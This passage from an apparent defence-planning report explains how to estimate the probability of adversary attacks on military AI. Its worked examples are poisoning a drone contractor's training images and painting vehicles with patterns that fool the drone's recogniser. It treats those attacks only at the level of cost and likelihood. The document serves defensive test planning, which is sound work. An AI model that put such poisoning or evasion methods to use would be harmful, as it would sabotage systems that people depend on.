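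The terms are too coarse for ranking unlikely attacks. An analyst would probably describe attack A (1.5%) and attack B (0.3%) both as having "almost no chance", even though A is five times as likely. Planners should therefore ask for a term only for the likelihood of an attempt, where the ranges are still informative, and then ask the analyst where in the range that likelihood falls.

Analysts separately judge how likely an event is and how confident they are in that estimate, given the evidence and reasoning behind it. ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. In a report on attack A, analysts might write that the hostile state is very unlikely to alter the contractor's images, and then, in a new sentence, that they have low confidence in this judgment because they know little about the unit that would do it.

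Low confidence widens the range around an estimate but does not make an attempt less likely, so a planner should never multiply the probability by the confidence level. An estimate of 15% might mean 10% to 20% with high confidence, but 5% to 40% with low confidence, the range used earlier for attack A. If the ranking would change within the range, the programme has a reason to ask for more intelligence before it finalises the test plan.

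Agencies do not agree on what confidence levels mean. In a paper written in 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024) found that the original 2007 directive did not define them. Most agencies gave the most weight to the quality of sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. The 2015 revision did not end the confusion, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. A planner who reads "moderate confidence" should ask what kind of report would change the estimate, and by how much.

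The directive also requires analysts to separate what sources reported from their own assumptions and conclusions, and to name, where appropriate, indicators that would change their judgment. For attack A, one indicator might be a foreign recruiter approaching someone who labels images. Planners should copy the indicators into the test plan so that somebody re-estimates the attempt probability if one appears.

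### What a capability tier measures

Some threat assessments sort attackers into tiers. *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a 2013 study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, uses six tiers.

| Tier | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| I | Use malicious code that others have written |
| II | Build its own tools from publicly known vulnerabilities |
| III | Find and use unknown vulnerabilities, often to steal data for sale |
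| IV | Do the same with organised, well-funded professional teams, criminal or state |
| V | Create vulnerabilities by tampering with products in design, manufacture or supply |
| VI | Combine cyber attacks with spies and military means, in many operations at once |

Only a few states reach the top two tiers. Defense One's *DOD highly vulnerable to cyberattack from sophisticated opponents* (2013) gave the United States, China and Russia as examples.

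An attacker's tier indicates the most it can do. The Defense Science Board points out that top-tier attackers use the simplest method that will work, partly to avoid exposing their better ones. Simple methods are usually enough, and US red teams invariably got into the Defense Department's networks with methods from tiers I and II. So a state in tier VI that could bribe one of the contractor's engineers may well start with a phishing email. A planner can't tell from the tier alone which of the two to test first.

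The ladder is also a poor fit for attacks on AI because it ranks skill at breaking into computer systems. Tampering with a contractor's images is the kind of attack tier V describes, but anyone can post mislabelled pictures on the open web and hope the contractor collects them. Attack B involves no intrusion once the army has a pattern that works.

The Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022) has five adversary tiers. A programme combines the tier of the adversary it expects with the type of mission, the system's dependence on computers and networks, and the impact of losing the system. The result is a risk category, which sets how strong the protection has to be. An upper limit on the adversary's capability suits this purpose because engineers want to know the worst attack the system must withstand. But the tier is the same for every attack by a given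 actor, so it can't help rank those attacks.

The Joint Staff wants programmes to ask some questions about a system's exposure that are more useful for ranking. These include whether anyone has tried to collect information on the technology or similar technology, whether there are known threats to the technology's supply chain, and whether anyone is known to have developed a countermeasure. The last question is whether a potential adversary has shown "the ability, or the intent" to use such a capability. Planners should split this question in two, because an adversary may have shown one without the other.

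### Evidence of capability and evidence of intent

Evidence of capability includes captured equipment, tools left behind after an intrusion, budgets, job advertisements and published research. Evidence of intent consists of orders, intercepted conversations, attempts to recruit insiders and repeated probing of a particular target. Some evidence bears on both. If the hostile state has broken into the contractor's network, it has shown that it can get in and is interested in the contractor, though it may only have wanted the drone's design.

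More evidence that a state is capable of an attack often changes the estimate very little. Suppose an analyst puts the probability that the state attempts attack A at 15%, and is 90% sure that the state is able to carry it out. If a defector then proves the capability beyond doubt, the estimate rises only to 0.15/0.90, or about 17%. Proof that the state lacks the capability would cut it almost to zero. The ability of an adversary in the top tiers is seldom in question, so for such an adversary the programme should focus its intelligence requests on intent.

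Capability also tends to change more slowly than intent. A state needs years to place agents in a supply chain or train a team of specialists, whereas intent can change in an afternoon when a leader signs an order. An estimate of intent therefore goes out of date sooner, and a twelve-year forecast of it is of little use beyond the observation that hostile states tend to stay hostile. The capability to attack AI may be an exception when researchers publish a working method, since, as the Defense Science Board notes, low-tier attackers can use sophisticated tools that others have developed and exposed.

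States can conceal a capability by not using it, or by working through criminal groups. A capability can also go undetected while it is in use. Between 1976 and 1984, the Soviet Union put bugs in sixteen typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. The bugs sent nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. US officials expected microphones and did not look for anything else. They learned of the bugs only from an allied intelligence service, and about 25 engineers with X-ray equipment then worked six days a week to find the modification. An analyst relying on the available reporting in 1980 would probably have concluded that the Soviets could not do this.

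Intent is easier to hide than capability, since it may exist only in a few people's heads, and a state can fake it. A government that wants to deter an enemy has a reason to exaggerate both its capabilities and its willingness to use them.

Military journals and doctrine are the easiest evidence of intent for a programme to read without a clearance. If an officer publishes an article in favour of corrupting an enemy's training data, at least one person in that army has thought of it, but that doesn't mean anyone plans to do it. Officers also write to win promotion or argue for a budget, and armies study attacks to defend against them. An analyst should give more weight to a text from a command that can order operations, and to an idea that recurs over several years and is matched by spending or training. Translations can also be ambiguous, because a phrase for "countering intelligent systems"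 could equally mean jamming a drone's radio link or fooling its model.

### How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

The largest public test of intelligence forecasts is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014). It scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a probability on a nine-point scale in internal drafts. Two outside experts determined whether the events had happened, and agreed on 90% of the forecasts that both judged.

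The analysts put 94% of the forecasts on the correct side of 50%, and their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, against about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The typical gap between a stated probability and the actual frequency was about 13 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were underconfident and their probabilities were too close to 50%. They were most cautious about the harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this is partly because the analysts had to defend their judgments to managers and senior readers.

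The study left out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and those without a number. Including them, with the vague ones scored as 50%, lowers the accuracy only slightly.

It is doubtful that this record carries over to attacks on military AI. The Canadian scale had no point between 0 and 10%, where the probabilities of many technical attacks fall. The events were also not rare. Their outcomes had a variance of 0.240, and a yes-or-no event with frequency f has variance f(1 − f), so they must have happened about 40% or 60% of the time. All the forecasts resolved within about a year. Most outcomes were visible, as elections and invasions are, whereas poisoned images may never be discovered. The study also excluded conditional forecasts ("if X happens, Y is likely"), and every estimate for attack B that assumes a war is conditional.

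Forecasts of rare events are hard to score. Suppose an analyst gives a 1% probability to each of 100 unrelated attacks, and none happens. The chance of that outcome is 37% if 1% is correct and 5% if the true figure is 3%. A hundred forecasts are therefore too few to distinguish reliably between the two, and few analysts will ever make that many about attacks on military AI.

It would be tempting to correct an analyst's estimate for underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that the Canadian forecasts became much better calibrated if they replaced each probability f with

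f^2.2 / (f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2).

For attack A, this would cut the attempt probability from 15% to about 2% and the chance of success from 1.5% to 0.2%, putting A below B. But they advise other organisations to study their own record before making their forecasts more extreme. If an agency's analysts are overconfident, this adjustment would make its errors worse. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, so few could do such a study at present.

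The Canadian results are still useful for estimating the chance of war in the drone's first year of service, which the overall probability of attack B depends on. One of the study's example forecasts was whether either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Planners therefore have better grounds for trusting an analyst's forecast about war than one about poisoned images.

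### The dispute over giving an adversary a probability

Some risk analysts object to assigning a probability to an adversary attempting an attack, even when the forecaster is skilled. The argument began with bioterrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of biological attacks with an event tree, a diagram that starts from an initial event and branches at each later step. Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices, such as which agent to use, much as they might for a valve failing.

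The National Research Council rejected this in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008). It argued that because terrorists adapt to the defences they see, analysts should calculate the probability of each choice from a model of the terrorists' decision. If analysts enter a fixed number instead, the tree will show that a vaccine against one agent reduces the total risk, but will not account for terrorists switching to another agent.

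Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities in 2010. They also argued that no single method was likely to be enough for terrorism, and that event trees could work alongside models of the terrorists' decisions. On this view, an analyst who expects terrorists to change their plans can adjust the probabilities in the event tree.

Brown and Cox's objection, that the attacker knows things the analyst doesn't, applies even to perfectly calibrated experts. Suppose the air force buys images from ten suppliers. One has left its image store open, and the air force doesn't know which. An analyst gives each supplier a 10% chance of being attacked, which is exactly right over many such cases. The hostile state has scouted all ten and will certainly attack the open one. A planner who tests only suppliers with an attack probability above 15% would test none.

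The example is a good argument against using the ten figures one at a time, but a weaker one against having them. The figures total 100%, so a planner who added them up would know that an attack was coming. Brown and Cox recommend robust decisions, which have tolerable results whichever option the attacker knows to be best. Here, that would mean screening the images from all ten suppliers as they arrive.

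The Council's point about switching matters most for test planning. A planner can't avoid estimating attempt probabilities, because anyone who gives ten days of testing to poisoning and two to painted vehicles has made a judgment about the adversary, even if unwritten. But a single fixed estimate applies only to the defences the adversary believes are in place today.

### Modelling the adversary's choice

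Adversarial risk analysis calculates the attempt probability from a model of the attacker's decision. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks set it out in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). The defender doesn't know the attacker's aims and beliefs, and describes them with probability distributions. Standard game theory instead usually assumes that each side knows what the other wants, or at least that both start from the same beliefs about it.

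The analyst first lists the attacker's options. Suppose the hostile state has one team that could work on the drone in the next 24 months. The team can poison the contractor's images, steal the drone's design files or leave the contractor alone.

Next come the payoffs, in arbitrary units. Leaving the contractor alone is worth 0, and theft is worth 8 after costs. Poisoning costs 2 units in staff time and risk of exposure. If V is the value to the state of a drone that can't see marked vehicles, and p is the state's own estimate of its chance of success, poisoning is worth

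p × V − 2.

The analyst doesn't know V or p, so gives each a probability distribution. The state might value success at 20 units (with probability 0.5), 60 units (0.3) or 150 units (0.2). It might put its chance of success at 5% (with probability 0.4), 10% (0.4) or 25% (0.2). The table shows what poisoning is worth to the state in each case.

| Value of success to the state | State expects 5% chance of success | State expects 10% | State expects 25% |
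|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| 60 units | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| 150 units | 5.5 | 13 | 35.5 |

The analyst then works out what the state would choose. It poisons the images only where that is worth more than the 8 units from theft, which happens in three of the nine cells. With realistic distributions, a computer would draw V and p at random many thousands of times, find the best option for each draw and count how often it was poisoning. Here one can add up the cells by hand:

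0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.18.

The attempt probability is therefore 18%.

The model also gives the chance of success conditional on an attack, which is the figure needed to meet Cox's objection to multiplying. The state's average estimate of its chance of success is 11% across all nine cells, but 18% across the three in which it attacks, because a state that expects to fail does something else. If the state judges its chances correctly, the probability that attack A is attempted and succeeds is 0.18 (attempt) × 0.18 (success given an attempt) = 3.3%. Using the overall average instead would have given 2.0%.

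The main advantage is that the analyst can change the defence and run the model again. Suppose the air force introduces screening that halves the chance of success, and announces it. The state's three estimates of its chance of success fall to 2.5%, 5% and 12.5%, it still prefers attack to theft only in the bottom right cell, and the attempt probability drops to 4%. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.04 × 0.125 = 0.5%. If the air force keeps the screening secret, the state attacks as often as before but succeeds half as often, so the chance of a successful attack is about 1.7%. On these figures, announcing the screening is better than keeping it secret. But announcing it also makes theft of the design files more likely, and stolen files could help the army to design patterns for attack B, so the planner would have to re-estimate B as well.

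If the state suspects screening but can't see it, the analyst has to guess what the state believes about the air force, and the state may also be guessing what the air force believes about the state. This guessing could continue indefinitely, but in practice analysts stop after a step or two because they have no evidence for further steps.

The greater weakness is that the estimate depends heavily on invented payoffs. If theft is worth 2 units instead of 8, the probability of an attempt rises from 18% to 48%. If theft is worth 14, it falls to 4%. Giving those two values a probability of 0.25 each, and 8 units a probability of 0.5, produces an average of 22%, but the range from 4% to 48% shows the uncertainty better. The model also assumes that the state weighs its options and picks the best. A real team may poison the images because its commander likes the idea, or pass up a good opportunity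 because two agencies are quarrelling over who should do it.

The model is useful for identifying which fact to request from intelligence agencies. In this case, the probability of an attempt depends largely on what else the team could be doing, and agencies may have reporting on that even if they have none on poisoning.

### How the four tests apply

An intelligence judgment is much easier to trace inside the agency than outside it. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe their sources and state their assumptions, but a planner without the right clearance may see only "very unlikely" and "moderate confidence". Adversarial risk analysis helps because a reader can dispute the value an adversary is assumed to place on theft without seeing the intelligence report behind that assumption.

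Intelligence analysts have the best track record of anyone a planner could ask about intent, but that record comes from one Canadian unit's forecasts of near-term political events. No comparable public record exists for attacks on AI. A programme could start one by scoring its analyst's answers to seed questions about intrusions at defence suppliers.

Two analysts who agree on a probability will use the same term for it, which makes disagreement easier to notice than with a score from 1 to 5. Analysts may still disagree about the probability, and they can mean different things by their confidence levels. They can use a payoff model to see where they differ, but it does not make them agree, as the range from 4% to 48% shows.

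Most threat reports deal poorly with how the adversary will react to new defences, because they describe the adversary at one moment and are usually written without knowledge of what defences the programme will add. A model of the attacker's choice is designed to account for that reaction. Even a crude model, with nine cells and made-up units, can show a planner that screening the images may lead the same team to go after the design files.

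## Using analogies to past cyber campaigns

Nobody has a count of attacks on military AI, but a planner can estimate their frequency from a set of similar past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. For example, spies have been breaking into software suppliers for decades, and the rate at which they get in might serve as a first estimate for attack A. The result depends heavily on the reference class, so it's important to choose one before seeing what number it gives.

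### The procedure

The planner first lists several candidate classes without looking at any counts. For attack A these might be intrusions at software suppliers, sabotage of other countries' weapons programmes, and theft by insiders at defence contractors. Someone who sees the counts first can easily choose the class that justifies the tests they already wanted to run.

Next, the planner states what makes a past case similar enough to include. For deliberate attacks, the most important features are the access route, the payoff to the attacker, how long the attack had to stay secret, how easily the victim could attribute it, and whether the two sides were at war. A case that involved months of hidden work inside a supplier in peacetime resembles attack A, while an attack during a battle, when the attacker no longer cared about secrecy, is closer to attack B.

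The third step is counting. Most published lists contain only the breaches, so the planner also has to find out how many similar suppliers existed and for how long.

The planner then corrects for cases that nobody reported. If two lists cover the same class, the planner can use their overlap to estimate how many cases both lists missed. Suppose one list has three intrusions, another has two, and one intrusion is on both. The second list includes one of the three on the first, so its two cases are perhaps a third of the total, which would be about six. The lists contain four between them, so about two are missing. The estimate is very rough with numbers this small. It will also be too low if both lists rely on the same news reports, and neither list can include an intrusion that the victim never noticed.

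The planner then adjusts the rate for differences between the new case and the class. If the contractor keeps its images on a network with no internet connection, the planner might halve the rate. Each adjustment is a judgment, and after four or five of them the original count has little effect on the estimate. One or two are enough, and the planner writes down the reason for each. Finally, the planner reports the result from every class on the original list, including the inconvenient ones.

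### Five campaigns and what they support

| Campaign | Access route | Payoff to the attacker | Time before discovery | Attribution | Peace or war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Malware carried into an isolated plant | Damaged centrifuges | Years | Press and researchers name the US and Israel, which have not confirmed it | Peace |
| SolarWinds | A supplier's software update | Stolen information | About nine months | The US blames Russia | Peace |
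| Predator video | An unencrypted broadcast | A view of what the drones saw | Unknown | Militants in Iraq | War |
| Viasat | The operator's management network | Lost communications in Ukraine | Almost none | The US, UK and EU blame Russia | Start of a war |
| Volt Typhoon | Network equipment and stolen accounts | The option of disrupting US infrastructure | At least five years in some networks | The US and allies blame China | Peace |

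Stuxnet was malware that changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges before researchers discovered it in 2010. The case shows that a state will spend years on hidden sabotage of a military target in peacetime, and that a system can be attacked even if it isn't connected to the internet. But delaying a nuclear programme is worth far more than hiding some vehicles from a drone, so we can't use this one success to estimate the rate of attacks on ordinary targets.

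The SolarWinds intruders put malicious code into updates of a network-management program, and up to 18,000 organisations installed it. This is good evidence for the access step of attack A, because compromising one supplier gave the attackers access to so many organisations. They then exploited about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, about 0.6% of those that had installed the code. But they wanted information, and an intruder who wants to read email may not want to corrupt anything. Planners must also fix the unit of counting, because SolarWinds can be counted as one campaign, one penetrated supplier, about 109 exploited organisations or up to 18,000 infected ones.

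In 2009 the press reported that militants in Iraq had used a $26 program to watch video from US Predator drones. The Pentagon had known since the 1990s that the video was unencrypted, but assumed that local adversaries wouldn't know how to exploit this. The case suggests that an enemy's apparent lack of sophistication is a poor reason to give a cheap attack a low attempt probability. It is a closer analogy for attack B than for attack A, since intercepting video and painting patterns on vehicles both exploit something the drone does in the open. But the militants only had to receive a signal, whereas an army that paints its vehicles has to find a pattern that works.

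About an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine in February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network owned by Viasat, a US company. They timed the attack for the start of a war, which is a reason to assign a higher probability to attempted attacks when assuming a war. The analogy is weaker for the attack's effects, because wiping a modem is obvious, while attack A works only if the model appears healthy.

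US agencies believe that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, entered US infrastructure networks to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. The campaign supports the idea that a state will seek access years before it needs it. It counts as a case if the event statement is "a state gains hidden access to a rival's critical systems", but not if it is "a state disrupts those systems", because the group has not publicly been caught disrupting them.

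### Forecasts before the invasion of Ukraine

In early 2022 many Western officials and commentators expected Russia to open its invasion with cyber attacks that would cripple Ukraine's power and communications. Russian hackers had already cut the power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and in 2017 their NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program and did billions of dollars of damage around the world.

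In 2022, Russia's hackers wiped computers at Ukrainian government offices and companies, disabled Viasat modems, and in April tried to cut the power again, though defenders stopped them. Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn, in *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0*, find a spike in disruptive attacks that year, which they link to activists as well as states. But the worst damage to Ukraine's power grid came from missiles and drones, beginning that autumn.

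So the forecasters were roughly right about attempts but too pessimistic about effects, where a broader reference class would have helped. The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Data (DCID) covers cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2020 and rates their severity from 1 (probing) to 10 (mass death). In the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, the researchers behind the dataset report that few incidents reached 5 or 6 and none went higher.

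The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the period it covers. In December 2023 a cyber attack shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million subscribers. A prediction of crippled communications was therefore wrong for the first weeks of the war but looks more accurate for the first two years.

Analysts still disagree about why the early effects were limited, and the reason matters for military AI. If Russia held back because it expected a quick victory and wanted the networks intact, the episode is weak evidence about how a state preparing for a long war would act. If missiles were an easier way to disable a power station, an army may likewise prefer smoke and nets to patterns designed to fool a model, and the attempt probability for attack B should be lower.

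### Datasets of state campaigns

Of the 433 incidents that the Modern War Institute counts in DCID, 61% were espionage, 28% were simple disruption, and 10.7% were more serious attacks that degraded the target. *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) gives a total of 429, but the difference is too small to matter. A state that gets into a rival's systems usually steals information, so most intruders at the drone contractor would probably copy the design files and leave the images alone.

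These percentages cover only incidents that someone noticed and publicly attributed. Sabotage is usually easier to notice than good espionage, so its true share is probably lower than they suggest. Poisoning is an exception because it is a form of sabotage that has to stay hidden, as espionage does.

Other collections are larger. The *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), covers 3,416 incidents from 2000 to 2024. The Maryland database, compiled by Harry and colleagues, has 16,382 events since 2014, three-quarters of them by criminals. Averaged over the years covered, DCID has about 21 incidents a year, EuRepoC about 137, and the Maryland database 1,239. A planner's estimate of how often cyber attacks happen could therefore vary by a factor of about 60 because the teams set out to collect different things.

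How events are collected also affects the pattern. In 2025 the Maryland team began searching news in more than 65 languages, and the US share of recorded events fell from 48.8% to 36.9%. Harry and colleagues think the drop reflects better coverage of other countries more than a change in the attacks.

These data are of little use for estimating attempts alone. EuRepoC (2023) includes a foiled operation only if the attackers had got into the network at some point, and Harry and colleagues exclude unsuccessful intrusions. A rate from either collection therefore covers both the attempt and access, so multiplying it by the 0.25 for access in attack A would count access twice.

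### How few published flaws attackers exploit

Statistics on software flaws are much richer. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. CISA lists a flaw only if it has an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, matters to US government or critical-infrastructure systems, and has a fix or workaround. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month* shows 1,805 entries as of late November 2026. The public register contained more than 318,000 flaws that spring, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, so CISA lists about 0.6% of them.

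The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will detect an attempt to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, used past EPSS scores to estimate how many flaws attackers had already exploited. Empirical Security, whose team helped create EPSS, puts the figure at one published flaw in 40 in a press release, *Latest version of the industry's leading exploitation prediction model* (2026).

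| Measure | Share of published flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| In CISA's catalogue, November 2026 | 0.6% |
| Mell and Spring, flaws published since March 2023 | 1.5% |
| Empirical Security, all published flaws | 2.5% |
| Mell and Spring, flaws published since February 2022 | 4.7% |
| Mell and Spring, flaws published since April 2021 | 8.7% |
| Mell and Spring, all published flaws | 14.6% |

Mell and Spring's figures alone vary by a factor of ten, although they changed only which flaws they counted. Older flaws have had longer to attract attackers, but Mell and Spring warn that the older scores are less accurate.

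Mell and Spring's method also shows how small probabilities build up over time. It combines the probabilities for successive 30-day periods the way an attack tree combines alternative routes. For a flaw in a plug-in for the website software WordPress, no 30-day probability exceeded 16%, but the combined probability over 19 months was 70%. A planner using a 30-day probability of 1% to estimate the chance of an event over 24 months would need to convert it to 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. The method treats the periods as independent, and Mell and Spring caution that small errors could grow if the periods aren't.

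A flaw that has been exploited somewhere is still unlikely to affect a given organisation. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of exploited flaws never turn up in more than 0.02% of organisations, or one in 5,000.

The Department of War's table-top guide suggests that teams use CISA's catalogue to "supplement or validate" their method of scoring likelihood. That makes sense for the ordinary software around a model. In 2026, for example, CISA added flaws to the catalogue in Langflow, a platform for building AI applications (The Hacker News, *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited*, 2026), and in LiteLLM, a gateway to language models (Recorded Future, *May 2026 CVE Landscape*, 2026).

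Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan* (2026) mentions an entry from 23 November 2026 that is closer still to attack A. It concerns MONAI Label, a server for labelling medical images. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), suspected China-linked attackers used a flaw in it to take over a university's server. Whoever controls a labelling server has the access that attack A needs, but gaining that access is weak evidence that the attackers wanted to alter training data.

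These statistics are a poor guide to attacks on the model itself. A recogniser's weakness to a painted pattern isn't listed in the register of flaws and usually has no patch, so it can't qualify for CISA's catalogue. EPSS relies on sensors in the networks of companies that buy security monitoring, which mostly record attackers trying known flaws on anyone who might have them. A foreign army deciding whether to poison one contractor's training images behaves differently from those attackers, and the sensors wouldn't detect it painting a launcher to fool a recogniser.

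### Counting penetrated supply chains

Suppose the planner finds 50 software supply chains comparable to that of the drone's image contractor, and learns that intruders penetrated 4 of them in ten years. As before, the numbers are invented. The rate is

4 / (50 × 10) = 0.008 per supply chain per year,

or 1.6% over 24 months. Four cases are few, and the 95% interval for the 24-month figure runs from about 0.4% to 4.1%.

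If half of the penetrations went unnoticed, the true number is 8, and the estimated probability that somebody gets into the contractor's supply chain for any purpose doubles to 3.2%. If only a tenth of intrusions would touch the training data, the probability of one that does is 0.3%. Both the half and the tenth are guesses, but the tenth is close to the 10.7% of DCID incidents that degraded the target. Adding the 28% that were simple disruption would raise that share to 39%.

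Multiplying by the 0.40 used earlier for effect gives the chance that attack A succeeds.

| Reference class for attack A | Probability over 24 months | Chance that attack A succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Known penetrations | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| All penetrations, if half went unnoticed | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Penetrations meant to disrupt or degrade (39%) | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Penetrations that touch the training data (10%) | 0.3% | 0.1% |

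The choice of reference class changes the estimate tenfold, and this time it affects the ranking. Attack B had an overall probability of 0.3%, so A ranks above B on every row except the last. But the event in the last row best matches the statement of attack A. The rows for known penetrations and for all penetrations assume that every intruder would alter the images, including those who came to steal the design files.

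The planner should therefore use 0.3% as the main estimate of an intrusion that reaches the images, and report 3.2% as the estimate if every intruder wanted to poison them. The number most worth improving is the share of intruders who would want to do so, assumed here to be a tenth. An intelligence analyst may know what past intruders at defence suppliers looked for, and incident reports sometimes record which files the intruders opened.

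The experts' estimates for attack A imply a 3.75% chance (0.15 × 0.25) of an attempt that gains access, about twelve times the 0.3%. The hostile state may have an unusual interest in this drone, or the experts may have been thinking of SolarWinds. The planner can show them both figures and ask why this contractor would be twelve times as likely to be a victim as the average supplier.

### Famous successes and missing failures

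Planners usually think first of Stuxnet and SolarWinds, which are well known because they succeeded on a large scale and were then discovered. Failed operations get much less attention. Suppose states attempt sabotage 100 times and succeed 20 times. If ten of the successes and two of the 80 failures become public, the success rate among known attempts is ten in twelve, or 83%, when the true rate is 20%.

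The same record understates attempts, since it contains only 12 of the 100. A planner who estimates both probabilities from famous cases will therefore overestimate the chance that an attack succeeds and underestimate the chance that one is attempted. The two errors may partly cancel when the probabilities are multiplied, but nobody can know by how much, and planners need the separate figures to choose a defence.

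Published lists of exploited flaws have gaps as well. GCVE's *KEV catalogs* compares several, including two that only partly overlap, with 1,307 and 2,803 entries. Security firms, CISA and volunteers each see different attacks.

### Whether new technology breaks the analogy

Attacks on AI models are so new that no past campaign involved a poisoned image-recognition model, so every reference class consists of other kinds of attack. This matters most when estimating an attack's effect. The sabotage of Iranian centrifuges, for example, doesn't show how many altered images it takes to make a model fail. Planners shouldn't estimate that number from past campaigns when engineers can measure it.

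Past cyber campaigns are a fair guide to who will try to attack military AI and how they will get in, but a poor guide to what they will do next. The organisations that would attack a drone's model are the intelligence services and armies that ran the earlier campaigns, with much the same budgets and fear of exposure. The routes in are often familiar too. Smith and Ingram argue that, for someone who already has access to the system, an ordinary cyber attack on its AI component is often more practical than the mathematical attacks that researchers publish. In their view the aim changes, since an intruder can now try to slow a model down or flood its users with false alarms.

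New tools, such as the AI agents used against MONAI Label, may also be making old rates obsolete. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws between 1 January and 27 November 2026, 45% more than in the same period of 2025. If penetrations of suppliers rose in proportion, the 1.6% would become 2.3%. But CISA may also have become quicker to add flaws, and a 45% change is small next to the tenfold difference between classes. Using only recent years would keep the rate current but leave fewer cases to count.

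The sceptic's case is stronger for attack B. Cyber campaigns are a natural reference class for tampering with a contractor's files, but painting a vehicle is more like using camouflage and decoys. If the planner lists only cyber classes at the start, careful counting will not correct the omission.

### How analogies fare on the four tests

A reader can trace an analogy more easily than an expert's impression. Anyone with the list can check the counts of 50 supply chains and 4 penetrations, and can see assumptions such as the tenth in the arithmetic.

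Forecasts of which software flaws attackers will exploit have a strong track record, but forecasts of other kinds of attack have almost none. Empirical Security can test EPSS against what attackers do next, and reports that the latest version scores 0.633 on a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect forecast scores 1. These are the developers' own results, but outsiders can check the scores EPSS publishes. Nobody has a comparable record for analogies about attacks on military AI, and the forecasts for Ukraine show that relying on a few vivid cases can be badly misleading.

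Two assessors who start from the same list of classes and the same cases should get nearly the same estimate, but if they choose their own classes, their estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten, as those in the supply-chain example did. An analogy can therefore look more objective than it is, and planners should be suspicious of an estimate from a single class.

Past rates reflect how attackers responded to the defences of the time, which gives them some advantage over a feasibility score. But if the air force starts screening the contractor's images, the rate of 4 in 50 does not account for the change. The planner could check what happened to suppliers after they introduced similar screening, though there may be only two or three.

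## Using the demonstrated cost of an attack

Past cyber campaigns are a poor guide to what an attacker can do to a model, but researchers have attacked models many times. Their demonstrations give a planner some idea of an attack's cost, meaning the money, time, skill, access and risk of exposure it requires. Cost affects the probability of an attempt because an attacker has little reason to choose an attack if another with a lower cost would achieve the same result.

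### What a demonstration proves

When researchers make an attack work, they prove that it is possible under their test conditions. The amount they spent is also an upper limit on its cost, since another team could presumably repeat the attack for the same amount and may find a cheaper way. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a more skilful team might have succeeded.

Like the exercises in ATLAS, though, a demonstration is not evidence that an adversary intends to attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases. In some of them, academics attacked a working product without malice, so it is unclear who else would make the effort.

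Published costs are also incomplete. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in dollars, which covered expenses alone, and none counted people's time. Researchers usually count queries instead, meaning the inputs an attacker sends to the model. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last. The third-place team needed 608 but submitted first, so an attacker in a hurry might well prefer its method.

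A planner can fill these gaps with an attack-cost ledger, which lists each thing the attacker needs. This example, for attack B (the patterned vehicles), uses invented figures.

| Line | What the army needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Paint and fitting for 100 vehicles | $300,000 |
| Labour and skill | Five engineers for a year | $1,000,000 |
| Knowledge of the model | A substitute model to practise on | $300,000 |
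| Access | Vehicles within the drone's view | Nothing extra |
| Number of tries | 20 test flights | $200,000 |
| Exposure | A 20% chance that the air force learns of the pattern early, at a loss of $1 million | $200,000 |
| Total | | $2,000,000 |

Labour makes up half of the total, and a research paper would probably not report it. The exposure line is the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss if discovered. For attack A, this could be the largest line, because a state caught tampering with another country's weapons may face sanctions or retaliation.

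The number of tries affects the chance of success as well as the cost. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of working at least once in ten independent tries. The army can test patterns on its substitute model as often as it likes, but the state may get only one chance to alter the contractor's images.

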